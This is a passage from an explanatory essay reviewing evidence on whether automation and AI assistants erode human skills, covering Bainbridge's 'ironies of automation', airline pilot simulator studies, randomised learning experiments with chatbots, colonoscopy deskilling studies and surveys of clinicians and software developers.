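An operator who takes over from an automatic system also has to work out what has gone wrong. To do that, he must know how the plant behaves, and people build and keep such knowledge by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted that most of the people then monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand, and were relying on skills that the next generation would never acquire. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators of manual plants used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but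 someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this.

Watching an automated system is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers can add an alarm, but somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make the operator write a log, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in. The company also usually bought the computer because it makes decisions faster and better than the operator, so the operator can't check them as they happen.

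Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general ways of solving problems as well as set responses.

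The paper is about five pages long and contains no new experiment, so its strength lies in its reasoning and the studies it draws on. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that machines had become faster and more reliable, but the problems described in the earlier paper remained.

Three decades later, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested part of the argument in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off various automatic systems. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three-quarters of that time in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. All 16 had trained to fly by hand, but only two ever practised with all the aids off.

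The pilots had kept their manual flying skill. On the way in to the airport, those flying without the autopilot strayed from the assigned course in only 1 of 48 cases. They missed more of their assigned speeds and altitudes than the autopilot did, but not by enough to rule out chance. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they made more speed errors with the flight director, a display that shows how to move the controls, than with no automation.

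The pilots found it much harder to navigate without the computer. Only one got through the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the old radio beacons, but four did not set the course for the final approach, although it was printed on their charts, and three went below the minimum safe altitude. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work".

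Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail and secretly turned off the system that would have warned the pilots of the failures. The pilots were good at noticing that something was wrong, but worse at dealing with it. When the altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 mentioned it, yet 12 followed the faulty instrument until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, all but one pilot flew slowly enough to set off the warning that the wings were about to lose lift. The usual response is to lower the nose and add power. Fourteen lowered the nose, but only five added power, and half the pilots set off the warning four or more times. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

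Bainbridge expected both hand and mental skills to fade, but these pilots' hand skills were only rusty. Casner and colleagues think that the mental skills may depend on whether pilots follow along while the computer flies. Automation was supposed to free pilots to think about the flight, but those whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56.

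Nobody tested these pilots before they spent years with automation, and there was no comparison group of pilots who had flown without it, so some may never have been very good at the tasks they failed. The study also had only sixteen volunteers. But the difference it found between manual and mental skills matches a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, in which newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their skill with the controls but forgot much more of the procedures.

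A real accident in 2009 closely resembled the simulator test. Ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Part of the problem was therefore a skill they had never learned, and more flying with the autopilot on would not have taught it to them.

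Automation has also helped make flying much safer than it was fifty years ago. Regulators now accept that pilots should still keep up their skills, because the rare failures that remain are the ones automation can't handle.

### What these machines left for people to do

In all four cases, people mostly kept the basic skills they had learned well, but did worse at whatever they had stopped paying attention to. Pilots, for example, could still steer but lost track of where they were. How much this mattered when the machine failed depended less on how much skill people had lost than on how obvious the failure was and how long they had to recover. Someone whose calculator has a flat battery can see the problem and borrow another. A wrong altimeter reading looks like a correct one, and the pilot may have little time to notice the error and recover because the aircraft keeps moving.

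AI can take over the parts of a job that these machines left to people. Suppose a baker wants to know whether she can afford to hire an assistant. With a calculator, she still has to list the wages, the rent and the likely sales, and doing so may remind her that she sells less bread in August. With a search engine, she can look up the minimum wage, but she still has to decide whether it matters. A chatbot with access to her accounts can choose the figures, do the sums and recommend an answer. She then loses some practice at understanding her own business, which matters much more than the practice she loses at arithmetic.

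She may also find the chatbot's mistakes harder to catch. A rough estimate will show that a calculator's answer is ten times too small, but she will find out that the chatbot left out August only if she knows her business well enough to ask about that month.

*AI and the ironies of automation*, a software developer's blog post, applies Bainbridge's paper to AI agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out many-step tasks by themselves. Companies often plan to have a person watch the agents and step in when something goes wrong, as operators did in the plants Bainbridge described. She argued that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them at a speed and by a method the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Companies buy agents largely for their speed, so they will be reluctant to slow the agents down.

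Most office work, unlike flying, can wait. A lawyer who doubts a contract drafted by an AI agent can put it aside until the morning, while the crew of flight 447 had only a few minutes. But extra time helps only a lawyer who knows what a good contract looks like, and a trainee who has always had agents draft contracts may not know.

The older studies also can't show what happens when people hand over many kinds of mental work at once, because each covered a machine built for one kind of task.

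## Do people who learn with AI do worse without it?

Research on satellite navigation and autopilots could seldom show that the machine had changed the people who used it. AI is easier to study because chatbots are cheap to provide and easy to take away. Researchers can randomly assign people to practise a task with or without an AI assistant, then test everyone without it.

Random assignment avoids a problem in the GPS research, where people with a weak sense of direction might have used GPS more. Participants take the final test without the assistant because, as with calculators, practice scores partly reflect the machine's work. Practice scores can be misleading even when no machine is involved. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, cites the established finding that practice which feels harder often produces longer-lasting learning, so an assistant that makes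 practice smoother may also make it less useful.

These experiments mostly measure how much people learn, and seldom how much skill they lose. If the group without AI improves by ten points and the group with AI improves by four, the AI group will do worse on the test because it learned less. It would be a mistake to call this deskilling, since nobody in the group lost any skill.

### A quarter of an hour with an assistant

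Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments of this kind on 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 increasingly hard fraction problems. Just over half had GPT-5 in a sidebar. Liu and colleagues had given it every problem and solution in advance, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared, and everyone faced three more problems alone. Their pay did not depend on their scores, and they could press a button to skip any problem.

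People who had practised with the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who had practised without it. Those who had used the assistant also skipped more of these problems, 20% against 11%.

The first experiment has a flaw that makes this gap hard to trust. Liu and colleagues wanted to study only people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, along with a few who failed an attention check. But people who knew nothing about fractions could pass by copying the assistant's answers. The researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people without the assistant and only 6 of the 191 with it. This removed many of the weakest people from the group without the assistant, while similar people stayed in the other group. If everyone dropped had failed all three final problems, both groups would have scored about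 55%. That assumption is extreme, but not unreasonable for people who had solved at most two of 12 problems.

Liu and colleagues recognised the flaw and ran a second, larger experiment to remove it. This time all 667 people first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped those who solved none, so the assistant could no longer affect who stayed in. They lost about 12% of each group. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the other group lost the assistant, in case losing part of the screen was itself a distraction.

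The gap shrank to six percentage points, 71% against 77%, or about one extra wrong answer for every five or six people on a three-question test. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so it is probably real. It remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at people who had solved all three easy problems. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could easily have been chance.

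Even the second experiment treated the groups slightly differently. Its instructions urged people without the assistant to use pen and paper and take their time, but did not give the others this advice. People who already had a pen in hand had an advantage on the last three problems that had little to do with AI. One of those problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also come up during practice, which favoured people who had worked it out minutes earlier over people who had copied the answer. That is a fair test of practice, but only over a very short time and on nearly identical problems.

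The third experiment used reading comprehension instead of fractions and found the same effect. The 201 participants read pairs of short texts that disagreed, for example about whether esports are sports, and chose how one author would reply to the other. After five practice questions, those who had used the assistant answered 76% of the final three correctly, against 89% for the rest. They also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the others. Answers given in under five seconds, too fast to have read the texts, counted as skips.

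### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues put more weight on the skipping than on the wrong answers. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treat a skip as a decision not to try, and thus as a measure of persistence independent of ability. Skipping does depend partly on ability, since someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions has more reason to skip. But skipped problems counted as wrong, and in each experiment the extra skipping was about half as large as the gap in solve rates. Some of that gap may therefore come from people who could have solved the problems but didn't try.

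Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. People who have just seen a problem solved in seconds may come to expect problems to take seconds, and so find ordinary effort unreasonable. And people who never struggle through a problem don't find out that they could have managed it. A simpler possibility is that people resented losing the help and had no reason to make an effort, because their pay did not depend on it. The tenant whose chatbot goes down might likewise put off writing to her landlord, although she is able to do it.

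If the loss of persistence lasted, it would matter more than a few points on a fractions test. It would also fill the gap that the brain-training research left in the dependence argument, because people who give up sooner might practise everything less. There is no evidence yet that it lasts. The practice took about 15 minutes, the test came straight afterwards, and nobody checked whether the participants were as persistent as anyone else the next morning.

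### Answers and hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or explanations, and 12% had not used it. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% for people who were never given the assistant. The people who mainly asked for answers also skipped more problems than either of the other groups.

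People chose how to use the assistant, so we can't conclude that asking for answers did the damage or that asking for hints would have prevented it. Those who asked for answers may have been less interested in fractions to begin with. Liu and colleagues point out that the groups scored about equally on the three easy problems at the start, but three easy problems can't distinguish people very finely and are a poor measure of who will keep trying when problems get hard.

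The people who ignored the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the people who had no assistant. They can't have learned fractions from a tool they didn't use, so they must have been unusually able or determined. If this kind of selection can produce a gap that large, it could also account for the 11-point gap between the people who sought answers and those who sought hints. Liu and colleagues say that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

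To find out whether the kind of use matters, researchers have to influence it themselves. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) did this by varying how many points people lost for using help. In the experiment, 124 adults put sets of six objects in order by following five logical clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then in one of three groups for twenty minutes, then alone again. One group had no help. People in the other two could press a button that revealed the right place for one object. Each press deducted a tenth of the point earned for a solved puzzle in one group and nearly a fifth in the other. The help was simulated and always right, so the experiment is about help in general more than about chatbots.

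Once the help was removed, all three groups were equally accurate. The group that had been given cheap help took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had no help and 87 for the group that had expensive help. All three groups had improved since the start. On a combined measure of speed and accuracy, the group without help improved the most and the group with cheap help the least, as we would expect if dependence weakens ability. But even if cheap help did no harm, a difference that large between those two groups would arise by chance nearly one time in ten, so this is weak evidence at most.

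Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of times they asked made no difference. People again chose their own habits, and the link was only just distinguishable from zero, but it suggests that trying the puzzle first matters more than asking for help less often. They also found that people's scores with help systematically overstated how well they would do without it. A manager who judges a trainee by her AI-assisted work is likely to overestimate her unaided ability in the same way.

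### A mathematics class with two kinds of assistant

The best evidence on answers and hints from AI comes from a school trial. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 as an aid for mathematics practice with nearly a thousand pupils. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, in about fifty classes from the ninth to eleventh grades, over four ninety-minute sessions. Some pupils had an assistant that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had one instructed to give teacher-designed hints and withhold the solution. The rest practised as usual. Everyone then sat an exam without AI.

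During practice, grades were 48% higher with the unrestricted assistant and 127% higher with the guided one. In the exam, pupils who had used the unrestricted assistant got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Bastani and colleagues concluded that these pupils had used it as a crutch. Pupils who had used the guided assistant largely avoided this harm.

The researchers decided which assistant each pupil got, so the difference in results can't come from keener pupils choosing hints. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving hints instead of answers, because the guided assistant also contained the teachers' knowledge of the material. The guided assistant also seems only to have prevented harm. Its users more than doubled their grades in practice but did about as well in the exam as pupils who had practised without AI, so the practice grades alone would have made the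 assistant look more helpful than it was.

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the pupils who used AI, including the high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned.

### Programmers and a new tool

Adults learning something for their work might use AI more wisely than school pupils, who often just want to finish their mathematics. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with software developers. Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, published an account of the experiment. The participants were 52 engineers, most of them junior, who had used the programming language Python every week for over a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. They built two small features with Trio, with or without an AI assistant, and knew that a quiz would follow.

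The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who had written the code by hand averaged about 67%. The developers with AI finished in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so on average they learned less and saved almost no time. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors. A likely reason is that people who write code by hand have to find their own mistakes, while people who receive working code don't get that practice.

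This result bears on both of the old worries, because developers who use AI to write code are supposed to catch its errors, and those who learned the library with AI are weakest at that skill. But the study had only 52 participants, and the true gap could be much smaller than the one Shen and Tamkin measured. They also found that developers who asked for explanations or posed conceptual questions did better than those who had the AI do the work. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern among people who asked for hints. In both studies, participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain the result.

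### When people learned more with AI

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont 35 minutes to learn about a technical subject that most of them knew little about (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write a 500-word essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or similar tools, and proctors made sure the other half did not. All the students then took a test without AI. About a week later they came back, not knowing there would be more tests, and took another test and wrote another essay, both without AI.

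The students who had been allowed AI scored 7 percentage points higher on the first test. That gain of 0.28 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. A week later, the AI group was still 4 points ahead. Graders also gave the AI group's unaided essays better marks, without knowing which group had written them.

This evidence is a little weaker because the gain a week later falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and because students in the AI group more often admitted to breaking the rules on the first test, though nobody broke them in the second session. Without the rule-breakers, the gain on the first test is between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how Contractor and Reyes identify them. They also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, so their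 result is not an outlier. However, many of those studies used specially built tutors, and some compared AI with something other than ordinary study.

The conflict with Liu and colleagues' results is smaller than it looks. In a fractions problem, working out the answer is the whole exercise, so an assistant that supplies it leaves nothing to practise. The Middlebury students had to understand a subject, and according to their chat logs, they mostly asked ChatGPT to explain things. They spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, and the test was about what they had read. They also had an incentive to try, because each correct answer earned a ticket in a prize lottery, and little reason to rush, because they could not leave for most of an hour.

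Like Liu and colleagues, Contractor and Reyes compared students by how they had used AI. Students who had it write for them handed in much better essays in the first session, but the advantage was gone a week later. Those who used it as a tutor kept most of their gain on the test. However, only about seven students had AI write for them, and students in this study had also chosen how to use it.

AI has also helped people learn at work. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support staff at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during text chats with customers, which staff could use, change or ignore. Staff resolved about 15% more problems an hour with it, and the newest staff gained most. During occasional outages, when the suggestions stopped, staff who had worked with the assistant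 still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived, and those who had used it longer kept more of the gain.

The outages were somewhat like the final test in an experiment, and they happened during people's real jobs after months of use. But the assistant was not randomly assigned, and a short outage can't show what would happen if it were gone for good. Contractor and Reyes cautiously describe the result as consistent with learning. The nature of the job may explain the good result. The AI had learned from the company's best staff, so each suggestion showed a beginner how an expert would answer, and the beginner still had to read it, judge whether it fitted the customer and carry on the conversation.

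### Brain recordings and a survey

The study that newspapers quote most often is weaker than any of these. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 54 adults write essays with a chatbot, a search engine or neither. Each person wrote in three 20-minute sessions over four months while wearing sensors that record the brain's electrical activity, according to the summary in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026). The chatbot users had less coordinated activity between brain regions and were worse at quoting from the essays they had just finished.

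Like the step counts in the research on physical fitness, the brain recordings in that paper measure activity rather than ability. People who let a chatbot do much of the work presumably think less, and so show less brain activity. One would also expect people to have trouble quoting an essay they did not entirely write. Only 18 volunteers came back for a session in which they swapped methods, too few to establish any lasting change, such as the accumulating "cognitive debt" that the paper's title refers to. Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that the study does not show permanent damage to the brain.

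Michael Gerlich's survey, *AI Tools in Society* (2025), found that people who used AI more also offloaded more of their thinking and did worse on measures of critical thinking, some of which were self-reported. But he surveyed everyone only once and didn't assign people to use more or less AI. Heavy AI use may weaken critical thinking, people who dislike hard thinking may turn to AI more, or something else, such as age, may affect both. Neither this survey nor a larger one of the same kind could show which explanation is right.

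### What decides the direction

Across the experiments, the most important factor seems to be whether people still do the thinking during practice that the later test requires. Randomised experiments are better evidence for this than comparisons of people's own habits, but their results are mixed. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which learners had the same AI tool and researchers steered some of them towards using it as a tutor. In four, those learners did better on later tests, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four tested Bastani and colleagues' guided assistant, which produced a gain of 0.18. In the fifth, a specially designed tutor did no better than plain ChatGPT. In the sixth, students given written advice pasted fewer questions into the tool, but their exam marks did not rise.

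The effect of AI on learning also depends on how people use the time it saves, which is step 2 of the dependence argument. The Middlebury students had to stay for the whole session, so they spent the saved time reading, but pupils at home can stop working. *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, reports those figures from research on more than 26,000 Chinese high-school students. Contractor and Reyes cite findings from Chinese secondary schools that the loss in exam marks was concentrated among the pupils who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but took as long as everyone else scored the same as those who did not use it. The slower pupils may be more conscientious, so this doesn't prove that the time made the difference. But it fits the experiments, and it suggests that trials which keep everyone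 in the room will make AI look better than it is for pupils working at home.

What people already know probably matters too. Contractor and Reyes mention a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. An expert can see why a suggested clause is better than her own, but a beginner may not be able to. Yet the customer-support study found the largest gains among beginners, perhaps because a good reply to an annoyed customer is easier to recognise than a good patent claim. Two studies of such different trades can't show how much prior knowledge matters in general.

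People are often poor judges of how AI affects their learning. The Middlebury students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25 points, more than six times the gain that Contractor and Reyes measured. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3 points, which was about right. These results and the Turkish pupils' overconfidence suggest that people can better judge whether AI is helping them learn by trying the work without it for an hour.

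Very little of this evidence extends beyond a few weeks. Liu and colleagues' participants had a quarter of an hour with the assistant, and the developers had less than half an hour. The longest delay before the test in the randomised trials described here was 45 days, in André Barcaui's experiment with 120 people. Fan reports that those who studied with unrestricted chatbot access scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test than those who studied in the traditional way. Trials of tutoring software are also short. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors approved, without changes, the great majority of the messages an AI drafted for pupils. But its researchers say that measuring lasting effects would take a different kind of study.

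Some studies cover longer periods, but none of them controlled who used AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose style of practice suggested reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly, except those who had reached the teams for major contests. The website does not enforce any ban on AI, so its measure of skill may also reflect some help from AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, used records from an online learning platform. According to Fan, it found that after ChatGPT's release students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI can solve, and their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones. The paper has not been peer reviewed, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for this divergence,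 but the fall in supervised scores could also be partly due to changes in who was studying and how they had been taught.

Fan says the shortage exists because different groups hold the two kinds of information. AI companies have records of millions of conversations but don't know what their users can do unaided, while researchers who test people unaided rarely have more than about a thousand participants. She concludes that no finding so far justifies a claim, in either direction, about whole populations. Many of the small studies also have too few participants, and she cites a review of 56 in which only 21% had enough to detect a plausible effect reliably. She proposes linking the chat records of people who consent with tests they take without AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or comments on their own attempts.

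## Do experienced professionals lose skills they already had?

Experiments on learners mostly show people failing to acquire a skill. To find deskilling, researchers have to test people who were already good at a job, without the machine, both before and after they get used to it. Few studies have done this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, looked for direct evidence that doctors get worse at working without AI after using it, and found only one study, on colonoscopy.

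### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. AI systems can now mark anything that looks like a growth on the camera's picture as the doctor works.

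Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 doctors had an average of about 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 at each centre after the system arrived, to allow time for the doctors to get used to it.

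Before they started using AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If AI caused the whole fall, about one patient in 17 went home with an adenoma that the same doctor would have found a few months earlier. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind closest to cancer, as often as before, so any extra adenomas they missed were probably less dangerous ones.

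### Was AI the cause?

The patients had changed too. More of them were men, who have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age, and the fall in detection remained. But they only split age into under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was not recorded in 37% of cases.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. But Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists. The count excludes screening colonoscopies,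 so the doctors may not have been much busier overall. However, this explanation raises more concern about comparing the patients, because those from the waiting lists may differ from those seen earlier.

Some of the fall could also be rates returning to normal after a chance high. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest before AI, as one would expect if those centres had just happened to have a good three months. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the five women accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections.

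Deskilling alone doesn't easily explain the results on days with AI. With the system on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. This gap could be chance, but a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors' own skill had slipped, the system should have made up for at least part of the loss. Detection fell on days with and without AI, which suggests that something affecting both had changed, such as the patients.

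Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in them had already got worse at working without it. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, replies in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI. She also notes that the Polish data leave out how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

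Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors had changed their habits. In eye-tracking research cited by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was marking growths. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the marks may keep looking less actively when she works without AI, though she could still search properly if she made the effort. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation", and suggest that doctors may have turned their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient if the cause was habit, but a habit is probably much easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

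In their published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors said the study was designed to generate hypotheses rather than draw firm conclusions. Press coverage has been less careful. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, wrote that the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities".

### Norway and Japan

The closest thing to a replication came from Norway in June 2026, and it found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after losing it. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then to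 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did better with AI, then returned to about the same rate as before they had it.

The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the Polish one, but a difference between the studies might explain the conflict. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both, and his Norwegian colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. If the effect is a habit of waiting for the AI's marks, it could fade once the marks stop for good.

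The studies also counted different things. The Norwegian doctors recorded polyps of 5 mm or more, judging the size by eye, while the Polish figure included adenomas of any size. If AI makes doctors worse at finding growths under 5 mm, the Norwegian measure would not show it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no benefit from AI and may have largely ignored it. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. If they did largely ignore it, they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

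A three-year Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues is also reassuring. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, some done with AI. In those done without it, doctors who already found adenomas in at least a quarter of patients kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that it came from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors can also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a small loss of skill.

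### How fast do unpractised skills fade?

Research on skill loss in general gives some idea of whether three months is long enough for deskilling. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. It estimated that people who stop using such a skill lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

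The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth in three months, even though they did nearly half of their colonoscopies in that period without AI. They had also learned the skill far more thoroughly than most people in these studies. A true loss of skill therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole fall.

How well someone learned a skill seems to matter a great deal. In their 1998 review, Arthur and colleagues describe "overlearning", practice that continues after a person can already do the task, as apparently the most important influence on how much people retain. They also found that people lose accuracy faster than speed. Earlier studies cited in the review found that people forget fixed sequences of separate steps, such as preflight checks, faster than continuous tasks such as steering. This fits the results for airline pilots.

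Spotting an adenoma is mostly a mental task judged by accuracy, so it is the kind of skill that fades fast, and only long practice protects it. However, 88% of the data in Arthur and colleagues' review came from laboratory studies, many of them using artificial tasks such as mazes, so the results are a rough guide to how a doctor's skills change over a career.

Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of a group of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is much clearer deskilling than the Polish result, because the accountants could no longer do the work and had not just become less careful. But the study covers only one group, and its experience suggests that losing a skill completely takes years.

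### What professionals fear

Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses in a survey of American health workers were concerned about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The market research firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses through online panels in March 2026, according to *Five trends expected to have an impact on healthcare* (2026). Wolters Kluwer stands to gain commercially from this concern because it sells UpToDate, a medical reference service that doctors can use to check an AI's answers.

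The survey measured concern about losing skills, not actual skill loss. Of the patients surveyed, 68% were also concerned, nearly the same share as among the nurses, although patients can't easily tell whether their nurses are losing skills. Results also vary greatly between surveys. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reported one in which 39% of clinicians were concerned about over-reliance on AI and the loss of clinical skills. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* cites another in which 88% of doctors were apprehensive, but that includes those who were only mildly so, which makes a high figure more likely.

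These fears may still be useful. Doctors who worry about their skills are more likely to practise them, and they know their own work better than outsiders do. But learners often misjudge what AI does to their abilities, and there is little reason to think doctors can detect a fall of a few percentage points in how often they find adenomas, since they usually don't find out when they miss one.

### Developers who would rather not work without AI

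Studies of software developers have recorded what people do as well as what they say. In early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study (METR, 2026). Developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI.

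Some developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were leaving some tasks off the list in case they had to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

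METR believes this makes its results unreliable, because the missing people and tasks are probably those that AI speeds up most. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less, but both results could be due to chance. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. It says only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have been affected.

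Developers' reluctance to work without AI does not show that they have become worse at programming without it. One developer said he avoided listing tasks that AI could do in two hours but would take him 20 hours alone. His choice would make sense even if he were as good a programmer as ever. But people who avoid working without AI get less practice at it, as step 2 of the dependence argument says, and that could weaken their skill later.

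Loss of skill could also distort measurements of AI's benefit. METR compares how long developers take with and without AI. If developers became slower at working alone, AI would look more useful even if the tools had not improved. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the same problem in colonoscopy trials. METR thinks the likely gain since early 2025 comes from better tools, and it is probably right, given how much the tools improved that year. Its experiment can't separate the two explanations, because it does not test whether developers' unaided performance has changed.

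### Why Go players got better

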